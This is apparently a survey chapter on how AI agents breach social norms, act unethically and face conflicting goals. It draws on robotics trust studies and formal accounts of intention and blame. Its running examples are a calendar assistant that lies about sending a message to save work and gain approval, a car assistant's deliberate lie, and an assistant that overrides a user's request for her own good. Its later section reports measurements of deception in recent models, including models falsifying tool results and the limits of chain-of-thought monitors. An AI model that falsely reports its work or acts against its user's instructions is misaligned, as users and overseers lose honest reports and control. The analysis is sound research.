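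Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, looked for harmful acts that people judge as they judge conventions. They asked whether it was acceptable for a ship's officer to give five lashes to a sailor who had been drunk on watch. Far more people accepted the whipping when the story was set 300 years ago, when it was common practice, than when it was set in the present. In another story, respondents were more willing to accept the physical abuse of military trainees when the Pentagon allowed it. In both stories, people's judgment of a plainly harmful act varied with time or authority, contrary to Turiel's account.

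In their reply, *The Morality of Harm*, Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009) repeated part of this work and asked participants to explain their answers. People who saw the harm as unjust, or as a violation of someone's rights, generally thought it wrong whatever the authorities said. Those who excused it often thought it served a purpose or the victim had agreed to it. On this reading, the whipping and training stories show that harm alone does not trigger the moral pattern, but unjust harm does.

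Some critics are more sceptical of the distinction between moral and conventional violations. Stich (2018), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, recounts how philosophers from the 1950s onwards tried and failed to separate moral judgments from other judgments about what people ought to do, and argues that psychologists have since failed at much the same task. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, doubts that the distinction matters much to philosophers who study moral judgment, because many researchers now think that no distinctive mental process produces such judgments. A defender can answer that a category may be real even if its features only tend to occur together, as the symptoms of a disease do. The flag and whipping examples would then be atypical cases rather than refutations.

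The four questions are useful to an agent even if the two domains are not, because each answer affects what the agent should do. If the manager's permission would make an act acceptable, the assistant can ask the manager, but if only the user's permission would, it has to ask her. If the rule is local, the assistant needs to learn where it applies before moving to another team. The seriousness of a breach affects how much of the user's time an apology should take, and the reason for the rule indicates what needs repair. An assistant that only classified the appointment as "convention" might learn to keep quiet next time but overlook that the user's boss has already heard.

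### How robots breach norms

Most of the direct evidence about machines and norms comes from robotics, where researchers use broader definitions than Bicchieri's. Giuliani and colleagues, who compared norm violations with technical failures in 201 videos of robots, assume that everyday encounters follow a social script, an expected series of steps. People use social signals to move through the script. For instance, customers who want a drink stand right at the bar and look at a member of staff. The researchers count it as a norm violation when a robot departs from the script or gives the wrong signal.

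This fits the robot that asked again for directions it had already received, but it fits the medical appointment less well. Somebody asked the assistant a question and it answered promptly, which follows the script for questions and answers. The offence lay in what it said and who was listening. A longer script could have the assistant say only that the user is busy at three, but that script would already have to contain the norm.

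Giuliani and colleagues counted 578 error situations in their videos and classed 427 (74 per cent) as norm violations and 151 as technical failures. These counts don't show how common each kind of error is among robots in general, because the researchers included only videos in which something went wrong, and 129 of the 201 came from two studies of the same robot bartender. Some norm violations also began as technical problems, as when a robot misheard an order and kept asking for it.

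The two people who coded the videos often disagreed, because one took a technical view and the other a social one. When a robot said it hadn't understood, the first coder saw a speech recognition failure, while the second saw a polite request of a kind people often make. They discussed every video on which their agreement fell below 75 per cent, and eventually decided to code everything from the participant's point of view. This is sensible for a study of how people react to errors, but it means that each count depends on a judgment about what the participant could see and how it would have looked to them.

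One customer at the robot bar shows how much can depend on that view. He had already ordered and was watching the robot repeatedly ask his companion for an order. He smiled, sometimes laughed, and kept glancing between the two. When the experimenter announced that the system had an error, the man stopped smiling and turned to the experimenter, although the robot kept asking exactly as before. Giuliani and colleagues treat this as a change from a norm violation to a technical failure, but only the explanation available to him had changed. In Strawson's terms, he had taken up the objective attitude. This is a single case, and the smile itself is weak evidence because, across all the videos, people smiled more during technical failures than during norm violations.

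*Social Errors in Human-Robot Interaction* (Tian and Oviatt, 2019) classifies errors by their effect on the user. A performance error lowers the user's opinion of the robot's intelligence and competence at a task, such as when the robot fails to hear a command in a noisy room. A social error violates a social norm and lowers the user's opinion of the robot's social skills and of their relationship, such as when the robot interrupts at a bad moment. Either kind can have a technical cause. For example, a slow processor can delay a robot's replies, which people may take for rudeness. A single event can also be both kinds of error. A robot that repeatedly fails to register a command may irritate the user until they give up on it.

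This definition avoids the coders' dispute over causes, but it makes a social error depend on someone noticing it. If the assistant reads out the appointment while the user is out of the room, and no colleague mentions it to her, her opinion of the assistant doesn't change. By Tian and Oviatt's definition there may have been no social error, even though the assistant breached the norm whether or not she found out.

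Their later work, *The Human Robot Social Interaction (HSRI) Dataset* (2025), is a collection of recorded encounters between people and robots that divides social competence into seven categories. They include emotion, engagement, conversational mechanics and knowledge state. An assistant can offend in each of these, for example by answering cheerfully when the user is upset, continuing to talk after she has turned to somebody else, or interrupting her. Knowledge state, meaning who knows what, describes the medical appointment better than the idea of a script does, because the assistant treated something that only the user knew as if everyone in the room knew it.

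In an online study, *Appropriate Robot Reactions to Erroneous Situations in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Cahya and Giuliani found that people rate a robot's recovery lower after norm violations than after planning errors. Participants judged seven possible robot reactions to three types of error, and they rated robots that tried to recover much higher than those that ignored the problem. Robots that apologised scored highest on average for likeability and perceived intelligence, and those that expressed regret seemed most human.

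The lower ratings after norm violations have at least two possible explanations. Words may make up for a breach of manners less well than for a bad plan, or the breach may already have lowered people's opinion of the robot, and with it their ratings of every later reaction. The difference matters to the assistant's makers because a better apology would help in the first case, but only better behaviour would help in the second. Participants' gender and personality also significantly affected their ratings, so a reaction that satisfies one user may annoy another.

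People also react differently to different norm violations. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, people said more to the robot after it cheated, but not after it cursed or insulted them. Turiel's two domains may explain only part of this difference. Cheating deprives the player of a fair result, whereas a curse is mostly a matter of manners, but an insult is also aimed at a person and did not have the same effect as cheating. People may have had more to say about cheating because they could dispute the score.

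### Why these breaches are hard to see

Many social norms are unwritten. Bicchieri gives the examples of not staring at people in the street and not touching people you don't know well while talking to them. Foreigners learn such rules by trial and error, and an agent that joins an office is in much the same position. A language model's training text will have included the widespread rules, but the rules that a team of eight has arrived at may not be written down anywhere.

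Prohibitions are particularly hard to learn by watching, because there is nothing to see when people respect them. Suppose the assistant has transcripts of two years of meetings in which nobody ever mentions a colleague's health. A norm might forbid it, or perhaps nobody was ill or interested. Bicchieri shows how far behaviour can mislead with the example of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described. They repaired their roofs at night so that no one could offer help and expect a favour in return. An observer would have seen hardly any exchange of favours, even though the Ik avoided help because they recognised a norm of repaying it.

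Asking people about their own attitudes can miss a norm. In the early 1970s, researchers interviewed landlords in Oregon, all of whom said they would rent to an unmarried couple. The same landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would. Social psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when people wrongly believe that their private attitudes differ from everyone else's, and Bicchieri thinks it can sustain norms that most people dislike. If the assistant asked each colleague in confidence whether they minded hearing about medical appointments, they might all say no, but a norm against mentioning them could still exist because each believes that the others mind. The assistant would need to ask what people think their colleagues expect.

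Even people who know a norm well may be unable to state it in advance. Bicchieri argues that we mostly follow norms without deliberating. Cues in a situation remind us of similar situations and the behaviour that seems normal in them. We often become aware of the beliefs behind that behaviour only when something surprises us. If the makers had interviewed the user before installing the assistant, she might have listed sensible rules but left out this one, because no human assistant had ever made her think of it.

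A norm also applies only in particular situations and to particular populations. The colleagues who must not hear about the appointment may include a close friend who is driving the user to the clinic. A rule against mentioning it would be wrong if the two of them were alone and she asked what time they should leave. Humans make such adjustments easily, though not perfectly. Bassetti, Borgo and Blanzieri stress that ordinary conversation is full of hitches and misunderstandings, and regard this complexity as a main challenge for social robots. An agent that treated every hitch as a breach would constantly interrupt people to apologise.

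Cultures differ in how much they tolerate breaches of norms as well as in which acts they forbid, which adds to the difficulty. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand et al., 2011) surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations about how strong their country's norms were and how far people tolerated those who broke them. It also asked how appropriate acts such as laughing, arguing or eating would be in places such as a library, a workplace or a funeral. Pakistan scored as the tightest country and Ukraine as the loosest. An assistant could therefore know a country's rules and still misjudge how much a breach would matter there. National averages are also a poor guide to any one person. Haidt, Koller and Dias found large differences between richer and poorer people in the same city, and Tian and Oviatt list individual differences and mental health, along with culture, as reasons users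 may perceive the same event differently.

The cues that remind people of a norm vary too. Bicchieri noticed that beach posters in Italy urging sailors not to pollute referred to "your" sea, while Swedish appeals for the same conduct referred to "our" environment. An agent that apologised for a breach by appealing to the team's shared standards might sound natural to one user but presumptuous to another who considers her health a private matter.

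Some norms apply only to machines. People may expect an automated voice on the telephone to say that it is a machine, and software that listens to a meeting to say that it is listening and whether it keeps a recording. They do not expect similar announcements from a human receptionist or an assistant sitting in on the meeting. An agent therefore cannot learn these norms by copying well-mannered people, who have never had to follow them. *The Human Robot Social Interaction (HSRI) Dataset* points out that robots also make errors that have no counterpart between humans, and that researchers often overlook these errors.

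Many of these expectations may not yet be social norms in Bicchieri's sense. An empirical expectation forms when people have watched others behave a certain way for a long time, and few offices have had software agents for long. The user may feel strongly that an assistant ought to check who is in the room before it speaks, without knowing whether other assistants do so. Her colleagues may never have thought about it. She then has a normative view with no settled practice behind it, and the assistant could upset her without breaching any norm her office shares. It would still have good reason to change, because it works for her.

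## Intentional unethical actions

The calendar assistant's false report would wrong its user whatever the norms of her office, which makes it a moral violation rather than a breach of convention, though the distinction is disputed. The false report was intentional only if the assistant chose the false answer, for instance because it would please her, rather than confusing this client with another. To tell these cases apart, we need an account of what it means for software to intend an outcome.

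### Two readings of "intentional"

On a demanding reading, intentional action requires mental states. A colleague who lies about having sent a message believes he never sent it, wants to avoid reproach, and lies because of that belief and desire. If chatbots have no such states, an assistant built on one can't lie in this sense.

A functional reading defines intention by what the agent's choice depends on. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who waters her plants but would not want to if they were certain to grow anyway. She therefore waters them with the intention of making them grow. In general, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent. This test does not refer to experience or understanding. Ward and colleagues offer it partly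 because other researchers often write that a system behaves "as if" it had an aim without explaining what that means.

The functional reading of the test for intention is based only on behaviour, so a thermostat might count as intending to warm a room because it stops heating once the room is warm. Ward and colleagues accept that this reading covers a very broad range of systems, and they think it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as rationally pursuing goals.

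A functional reading of intention is usually enough for an agent that has to notice and repair its offences. If an assistant says false things because they please people, its makers have to change what it gains from pleasing people, whether or not it has a mind.

### Calculating intention and blame

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention and blame separately. They describe an agent by the situations it considers possible, the probability it gives to each, and the utility it assigns to each outcome. They then compare what the agent did with what it could have done.

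For blame, call the bad outcome φ, the agent's action a and an alternative action a′. The starting point is how much likelier the agent made the outcome:

δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′))

If the alternative would have cost the agent more, the blame shrinks. Here c is the expected cost of an action, and N is a number larger than any of the costs:

blame relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

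The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value obtained by comparing its action with each alternative. The larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include cost because of cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom's death depended entirely on Bob's inaction, but we don't usually blame Bob for it.

One way to find out what an agent intended is to hold some outcomes fixed at the values they would have had under its actual choice, and ask whether a different choice would then have been at least as good for the agent. If so, and if fixing only some of those outcomes would not have been enough, the agent intended to affect that set of outcomes.

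Suppose the calendar assistant has two options when the user asks about the message, and it is certain that she will believe whatever it tells her. The numbers are invented.

| | Say the message has gone out | Admit it has not, and send it now |
|---|---|---|
| User thinks the assistant did the job on time | Yes (+10) | No (0) |
| Work for the assistant | None (0) | Some (−2) |
| Total utility for the assistant | 10 | −2 |
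| Chance that the client gets no warning in time | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The assistant lies, because 10 is more than −2. Its reasons come out as follows:

- If the user would think well of it either way, honesty is worth 10 − 2 = 8. It still lies, to save itself the work.
- If honesty involved no work, it would be worth 0. The assistant still lies, for her good opinion.
- If both were guaranteed, honesty would be worth 10, the same as lying, and the assistant would have no reason left to lie.

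The agent therefore intends both to create the false belief and to save work. Either motive alone would be enough to keep it lying, so the definition has to cover sets of outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it if one of them were certain to survive, so a test that considered each death separately would wrongly imply that he intended neither.

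By contrast, guaranteeing that the client stays uninformed would leave the utility of honesty at −2, because the assistant's utility does not depend on what happens to the client. The client's ignorance is a side effect, like the damage in Ward and colleagues' example, in which Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob knew that the car would burn, but he would have started the fire even if the car had been safe.

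The assistant can still be to blame for side effects. It raised the chance that the client would get no warning by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Honesty would have cost it 2 more, so with N set at 10, its blameworthiness for the missing warning is 0.7 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.56. The lie also made it certain that the user would hold a false belief, and the assistant's blameworthiness for that is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

With a third option, the assistant can admit the omission and leave the user to phone the client. This takes no work for the assistant, and the client's chance of missing the warning is again 0.2. Guaranteeing the user's good opinion would now be enough to make honesty as attractive as lying, so the assistant no longer lies to save work, only to deceive the user. Its blameworthiness rises to 0.7 for the client and 1 for the false belief, because it could have avoided both without doing any work.

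### How far the definitions depend on the model

The verdict can depend on which options, outcomes and utilities the modeller chooses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, which loops back to the main line. A man on the loop would stop the trolley with his body. If the model represents the trolley hitting him and his death as separate events, the person who pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If a single event covers both, she intends the death. They think the single-event model is appropriate for someone who can't imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

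The assistant's makers could face the same dispute. The table lists the user's false belief and the client's lack of warning separately. A critic could say that deceiving the user about the message is the same thing as leaving the client uninformed, and both would be intentional in a model that merged them.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't always use the agent's own probability estimates when they measure blame. If a doctor thinks a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings, they would use the probabilities he should have had. Similarly, underestimating the risk to the client would not excuse an assistant that had evidence of the true risk in its records.

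Ward and colleagues build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, but found a fault in how it identifies the particular result an agent intends. In their example, a recommendation algorithm earns a reward whenever a user watches. The reward is high when the user falls asleep with the app running, but the algorithm can't make the user fall asleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition picks out the best result the agent thinks possible, so the algorithm would intend the watching only when the user is asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the algorithm intends the watching only in circumstances where its choice of content causes it. They prove that, under this definition, an agent can't intentionally cause something it believes it can't affect.

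### Inferring intention from behaviour

Nobody can directly observe a real assistant's utilities, so Ward and colleagues propose testing for intention through behaviour alone, by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this test gives the same results as their main definition for an ideal agent. Such an agent responds optimally to every change in its circumstances and drops a course of action once it gains nothing from it.

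They apply the test to a program that earlier researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the character, the program ignored it and carried on to the end. Getting the coin had therefore not been a sufficient reason for the program's behaviour, although it had looked like one. A second program, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

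Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by changing its prompt. When someone with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had intended to get the person medical help. In another test, they instructed it to make a user mention bananas. It steered the conversation towards bananas and stopped once the user had mentioned them.

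The calendar assistant's makers could use the same method by rerunning the conversation with the user already convinced that the client knows about the delay. If the assistant now reports that it sent nothing, its earlier answer was probably meant to convince her. If it still claims to have sent the message, confusion becomes more likely, although an assistant that lies from habit would do the same.

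However, changing a prompt can change more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test would imply that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have alerted the model to what it was translating, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The assistant's makers would have to watch for a similar problem. If the user says that the client has just thanked her for the warning, the assistant may reasonably conclude that its own record is wrong.

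### How people decide whom to blame

*A Theory of Blame* (2014), by the psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe, describes how people usually assign blame. They notice a bad event and work out whether an agent caused it. Then they ask whether the agent acted intentionally. If they think it did, they consider its reasons, which may justify the act or make it look worse. If they think it didn't, they ask whether the agent had a duty to prevent the event and was able to.

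Suppose the client complains to the user that nobody mentioned a delay. The user traces the problem to the assistant and has to decide whether it lied. If she thinks it did, she'll want to know whether it was trying to look good or to spare her worry before a difficult presentation. If she thinks it was confused, she'll ask whether it could have checked. It had just read its record, so confusion is a weak defence. To answer her question, the assistant has to explain its reasons if she thinks it lied, and describe its safeguards if she thinks it made a mistake.

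Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame takes account of the drawbacks of honesty, but not of whether the agent lied out of kindness or vanity. They also cite Fiery Cushman's finding that people judge how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, while their judgments about punishment also depend on what the act caused. In the case where an automatic process sends the client's message anyway, the user might think the lie just as wrong but want less done about it.

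Moral judgment also affects whether people call an act intentional. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. The chairman learns that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and starts the programme for the profits. In this version, 82 per cent said that he harmed the environment intentionally. In the other version, the programme would help the environment and he is equally indifferent, but only 23 per cent said that he helped it intentionally.

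By the formal definitions, the chairman intended neither effect. The user may similarly insist that the assistant left her client uninformed on purpose, even though what happened to the client played no part in its choice. Legally, she is sometimes right. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent, but lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. For example, a person who bombs a plane to claim insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers.

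Philosophers disagree about how to interpret Knobe's finding. The badness of an effect may be part of what people mean by "intentional", or people may use the word loosely to express blame. If badness is part of the meaning, whether an agent acted unethically helps to determine whether it acted intentionally, so we can't answer the two questions separately. This is a good reason to define intentional unethical actions by what the agent chose as an end or a means, and to treat harmful side effects as a matter of blame. A user who calls a side effect intentional may still have a valid complaint.

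### Teammates that behave unethically

Few experiments have examined how people respond to unethical machines. In *Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2024, cited by Harland and colleagues with its earlier date of 2022), 40 teams, each with two people and an autonomous teammate, completed three missions in a simulated task. In each mission the autonomous teammate did something ethical or unethical, then gave an apology or a denial. The researchers measured trust in the team, in the machine and in the other person, how ethical the machine seemed, and how well the team did.

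According to Harland and colleagues, neither an apology nor a denial restored trust after unethical conduct, and there was no significant difference between them. This is weaker evidence against apologising than it sounds. If the teams were evenly spread over the four combinations of conduct and response, each combination had only ten, too few to detect a modest difference. The apology and the denial were also vague. Both referred only to "any negative outcomes", and an apology that names no offence gives people little reason to think that the machine knows what it did.

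Textor and colleagues (2022) collected participants' comments in a linked study, which Harland and colleagues also summarise. People who had seen the machine behave unethically and then apologise were dissatisfied, and one complained that it had given no true explanation and no reasoning. When the machine had behaved ethically, participants found its apology insincere and its denial irresponsible. They found the unethical machine's denial understandable, though that doesn't mean they trusted the machine. Perhaps people find an apology or a denial odd from a machine that has done nothing wrong, but expect wrongdoers to deny things.

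Trust may partly recover over time, even when what the AI says doesn't restore it. In a related experiment, *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, an AI teammate's unethical actions affected nearly every measure of trust, but by the third mission trust in it had returned to its first-mission level. People may have forgiven the AI or just got used to it.

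Other research on robots also gives little support for any particular kind of verbal response. *When Robots Say No* (2025) summarises work by Esterwood and Robert, who tried apologies, denials, promises and explanations after a series of violations. None fully repaired people's trust in the robot's integrity. However, the robot kept offending, so trust may have had no time to recover between violations.

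Research on people suggests that after an integrity violation, a breach of trust that suggests bad principles, denial works better than apology, because an apology confirms the bad principles while a denial leaves room for doubt. Denial may not help robots in the same way. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a competitive game against a robot that broke a promise to them. The robot presented the breach as a matter of either competence or integrity, and then apologised or denied it. Players were most likely to retaliate when it presented the breach as one of integrity and denied it. Studies reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) also indicate that denial can, in some conditions, work less well than making no attempt to repair trust. Denial probably helps only while the other person is unsure what happened, and the players in the 2019 experiment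 had just seen the robot break its promise.

### The driving assistant that lied

Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, studied a lie with a good motive. They had 341 people online and 20 in person drive a simulated car while rushing a friend to hospital. To discourage reckless driving, the car's voice assistant falsely claimed that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised the driver to keep below 20 miles per hour. Afterwards, participants learned that the claim was false, and the assistant gave one of several responses, some of which admitted the lie.

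Harland and colleagues report that the apology with a moral admission did worst at restoring trust, and that not acknowledging the lie did best. They are inconsistent about the apology that also explained the lie. In one passage they give it an advantage over admitting nothing, but in another they rank the response with no admission or apology above all others. Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked, reported more clearly in 2023 that a plain "I'm sorry" that did not mention lying repaired trust best, and that an explanation worked best among people who learned of the lie from the assistant. None of the apologies restored trust completely.

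The explanation's success fits Malle and colleagues' account. Someone who concludes that the assistant lied on purpose then wants to know why, and concern for the driver's safety is a better reason than most.

Successful concealment raises an ethical problem. A response that doesn't mention the lie lets the driver assume that a sensor failed, so it preserves trust by misleading the driver a second time. The driver would also wrongly expect a new sensor to solve the problem. A company that trained its assistant to maximise users' trust could end up rewarding it for covering up its wrongs.

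Harland and colleagues point out that the trust studies generally don't discuss this problem. They argue that accurate trust is better for a long relationship than inflated trust, and that a confession of wrongdoing should lower trust unless the listener believes the offender has reformed. On that view, the moral admission may have worked properly by giving drivers a reason to be more careful. They add that some participants only learned from the admission that the assistant had lied, so the experiment can't show how an admission would affect a user who already knew about the lie.

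The car's assistant may have reason to choose the moment of its confession carefully, perhaps waiting until the car has stopped, because the lie was meant to keep the driver safe and confessing might make the driver ignore good advice in the next emergency. But this doesn't justify letting the driver go on believing the lie about the sensor. The calendar assistant has even less of a defence for its silence, since its lie protected only itself and the client is still waiting.

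### Whether people see wrongdoing in machines

Zhang and colleagues (2023) claim that people attribute robots' failures to incompetence rather than bad principles. According to Harland and colleagues, the 2023 study compared three kinds of technical error: a relevant but incorrect action, an action that made no sense, and a failure to act. An apology in which the robot took the blame worked best for the first two.

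Their claim is reasonable for technical errors, but nobody in the study met a robot that lied or cheated. Even so, participants who thought a failure was more severe gave the robot lower scores for both integrity and competence. If people never applied integrity to robots, it is not obvious why both scores would fall together.

People also distinguish between kinds of deception by robots. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study in which 498 people each read one of three stories. In one, the robot lied about something outside itself. In another, it hid a capacity it had, and in the third, it gave signs of a capacity or an inner state it lacked. Readers rated hiding a capacity as the most deceptive and approved of it least. The researchers also asked whether anyone else was involved in the robot's behaviour. This is a sensible question because a reader can see deception in what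 a robot does and blame the company that built it.

Rogers and colleagues' explanation of their result may reconcile these findings. They suggest that people initially assume a car's assistant has no moral agency, so they take a false warning for a malfunction. An admission of lying breaks that assumption, and people then see the false warning as a moral violation. If they are right, people rarely suspect a machine of bad principles but will when the evidence is clear enough.

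Even if every user thought the assistant had lied, one could still object on philosophical grounds that it had not acted unethically. Moral agents can understand reasons and answer for what they do. If the assistant can't, its output may be more like a wrong reading from a faulty fuel gauge than an unethical action.

The calendar assistant, as described in the table, gives a false answer because of the effect it will have on the listener. The comparison with a gauge leaves this out, since a faulty gauge gives the same wrong reading whether or not anyone looks at it. Better records would not fix the assistant as recalibration fixes a gauge, because its record was already correct.

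Defenders of the objection can accept all this and still deny that the assistant is to blame. They may be right, but the user was entitled to an honest answer about her work and didn't get one, and somebody has to account for that. If the assistant can't, the responsibility falls on those who trained it to value her approval above the truth, or who gave it the job without checking. We can therefore use "intentional" to describe how the assistant chose its answer and leave open who deserves the blame.

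Users' beliefs about machine minds can affect how well an apology works. Harland and colleagues report that, in another of Esterwood and Robert's studies, apologies repaired more trust among people who thought the robot could have experiences such as emotions. Whether they thought it could pursue goals made no significant difference. The functional reading of intention concerns goals, so an assistant may satisfy it and still apologise to someone who thinks it cannot feel sorry.

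### Measuring deception in recent models

The machines in these experiments behaved badly because researchers had told them to. Since 2025, developers have also measured how often their models deceive people without such instructions. They publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and known faults.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, to find answers that misrepresent what the model thought or did. In a large sample of conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, the monitor flagged 2.1 per cent of responses from the reasoning version of GPT-5, compared with 4.8 per cent for an earlier model, o3. Such responses are similar to the false report, where the assistant might note in its working that it had sent nothing, then claim that it had. Because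 the monitor depends on what the model writes down, the lower figure could mean that the newer model deceives people less, or that its working reveals less.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) uses a different method. It asks a model neutral questions to find out what it takes to be true, then gives it a reason to answer differently. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's answers to the neutral questions, which separates lying from ignorance. In its model card for Grok 4 (August 2025), xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 43 per cent on this test. OpenAI sampled mostly ordinary requests, while the benchmark consists of situations designed to elicit lies, so the difference between 2 and 43 per cent doesn't show that one company's model is far more honest than the other's.

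Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that the model occasionally falsified a software tool's result when the tool failed or returned something unexpected. This is even more like the calendar assistant's fault. All three companies have since released newer models, so none of these findings describes the latest systems, but they show that the false report is a realistic example for an assistant that uses tools.

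A model can know that a statement is false without intending to deceive anyone with it. A model that invents a tool's result might be trying to satisfy the user, or it might be continuing a familiar pattern in which the tool works. Developers could check by adapting Ward and colleagues' test and repeating the task after making clear that an honest report that the tool failed would satisfy the user just as well. If the false results disappear, the model was probably producing them to gain the user's approval. If they continue, the developers should look for another cause.

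## Conflicting goals

The calendar assistant did not lie or break any rule of manners when it filled the user's free evening with a call, as her employer had instructed. Harland and colleagues trace conflicts like this one to a mismatch between the agent's goals and the user's, or between their ways of pursuing a shared goal. But a mismatch does not always cause a conflict, since people and their software often have different goals without getting in each other's way.

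### When two goals conflict

The usual way to define conflict between goals precisely comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. It is Pareto-efficient if no other available policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Two goals conflict when no available policy is best for both. If the agent has a finite number of policies, this means that at least two efficient policies score differently. Efficiency alone doesn't imply conflict, because a policy that is best for both goals is also efficient.

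Suppose a client wants a call, the employer wants it to happen soon, and the user wants to keep her evenings free. The scores, out of 10, are invented.

| Slot | Employer's aim | User's wish |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | 10 | 2 |
| Friday, 8 a.m. | 7 | 7 |
| Next Wednesday afternoon | 3 | 10 |
| Friday evening | 6 | 2 |

No slot scores 10 for both, so the goals conflict. Friday evening is worse than Friday morning for both people, so an assistant that booked it would take up the user's evening without benefiting the employer. The other three slots are efficient. Moving the call from Friday morning to Thursday evening raises the employer's score by 3 points and lowers the user's by 5.

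The Pareto condition doesn't determine which of the efficient slots is best. If the two people count equally, Friday morning scores highest with 14 points, against 13 for Wednesday and 12 for Thursday evening. If the employer counts double, Thursday evening scores highest with 22, against 21 for Friday and 16 for Wednesday, and the user may lose her evening because of a weight she never saw.

Whether goals conflict also depends on the available options. If the client could talk at four on Thursday and the user was free then, that slot would score 10 for both and there would be no conflict. An assistant that hasn't asked the client about other times doesn't yet know whether it faces a conflict.

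### Four forms of conflict

In the case of the lost evening, the agent's task conflicts with the user's wish. Her employer assigned the task, but the agent's maker could equally have done so, for instance by designing the agent to keep people using the app.

An agent and its user can also share a goal but disagree about the means. Suppose both want a client to know about a delay. The user would rather phone him on Monday because he takes bad news badly in writing, but the agent emails him at once. Evidence about how the client reacts could settle this disagreement, but it couldn't settle whether a meeting matters more than the user's evening.

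Sometimes two people make incompatible requests. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks a household robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter, but another family member has told it to leave the counter alone because of fresh paint. The robot puts the groceries on the kitchen table and explains why.

Lee and colleagues had 162 people online each read four versions of one of six stories about a robot in difficulty. Three of the stories involved conflicting requests. In one version, the robot offered neither an alternative nor an explanation. In the other three, it found an alternative and gave an explanation, which varied in detail. Participants trusted the robot more, and were more satisfied with it, when it offered an alternative and an explanation. The effect of the explanation can't be separated from that of the alternative, because every version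 with an alternative also had an explanation.

Lee and colleagues also found that safety, privacy and complexity could call for a different approach, and they explored this with 24 people and a physical robot. Privacy is a particular problem for an assistant that deals with several people. If a colleague asks why he can't meet the user at three o'clock, a full explanation would reveal her medical appointment.

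Finally, a user's request can conflict with her interests, as when she tells the assistant to delete the medical appointment to make room for a client. This is a conflict for the assistant only if it tries to serve her interests as well as carry out her requests. An assistant that only carried out requests would delete the appointment, and she might regret it.

The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone (1998), in *Towards a Theory of Delegation for Agent-Based Systems*, explain how a helper's willingness to help can create conflicts. In their account, people delegate when they rely on another agent's action as part of their own plan. They may specify the action closely or leave the agent to work out the details. An intelligent helper is more useful when it has more freedom, but it also has more chances to do something unwanted. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish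 several levels of help, which the request to delete the appointment can illustrate:

- Literal help does exactly what the user asked. The assistant deletes the appointment and books the client.
- Over-help does more than she asked, to serve a wider plan that the helper attributes to her. The assistant also cancels her taxi to the clinic.
- Critical help gets the result she wanted by changing what she asked for. The assistant finds the client a slot at four, so that she can keep the appointment.
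- Hyper-critical help serves an interest that she left out of account. The assistant keeps the appointment and turns the client away, because it thinks her health matters more.

Literal help requires the assistant only to understand her words. The other levels also require guesses that can be wrong. She may have meant to take the taxi to the client's office, or the clinic may already have offered her a better date. Critical help is the safest of these departures from her request if the assistant proposes the four o'clock slot before booking it. The assistant may find an option that removes the conflict, and she can still say no.

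### Robots that interrupt

Tewari and Lindgren (2022), in *Expecting, understanding, relating, and interacting*, showed 20 people aged 23 to 72 videos of a small humanoid robot talking to someone at home, mostly about health. A hidden operator controlled the robot, and the researchers had scripted breakdowns with four causes: missing facts, not knowing how to do something, ignorance of social norms, and conflicting motives or priorities. The robot could use four types of dialogue: seeking information, inquiring into an open question, deliberating about what to do, and persuading.

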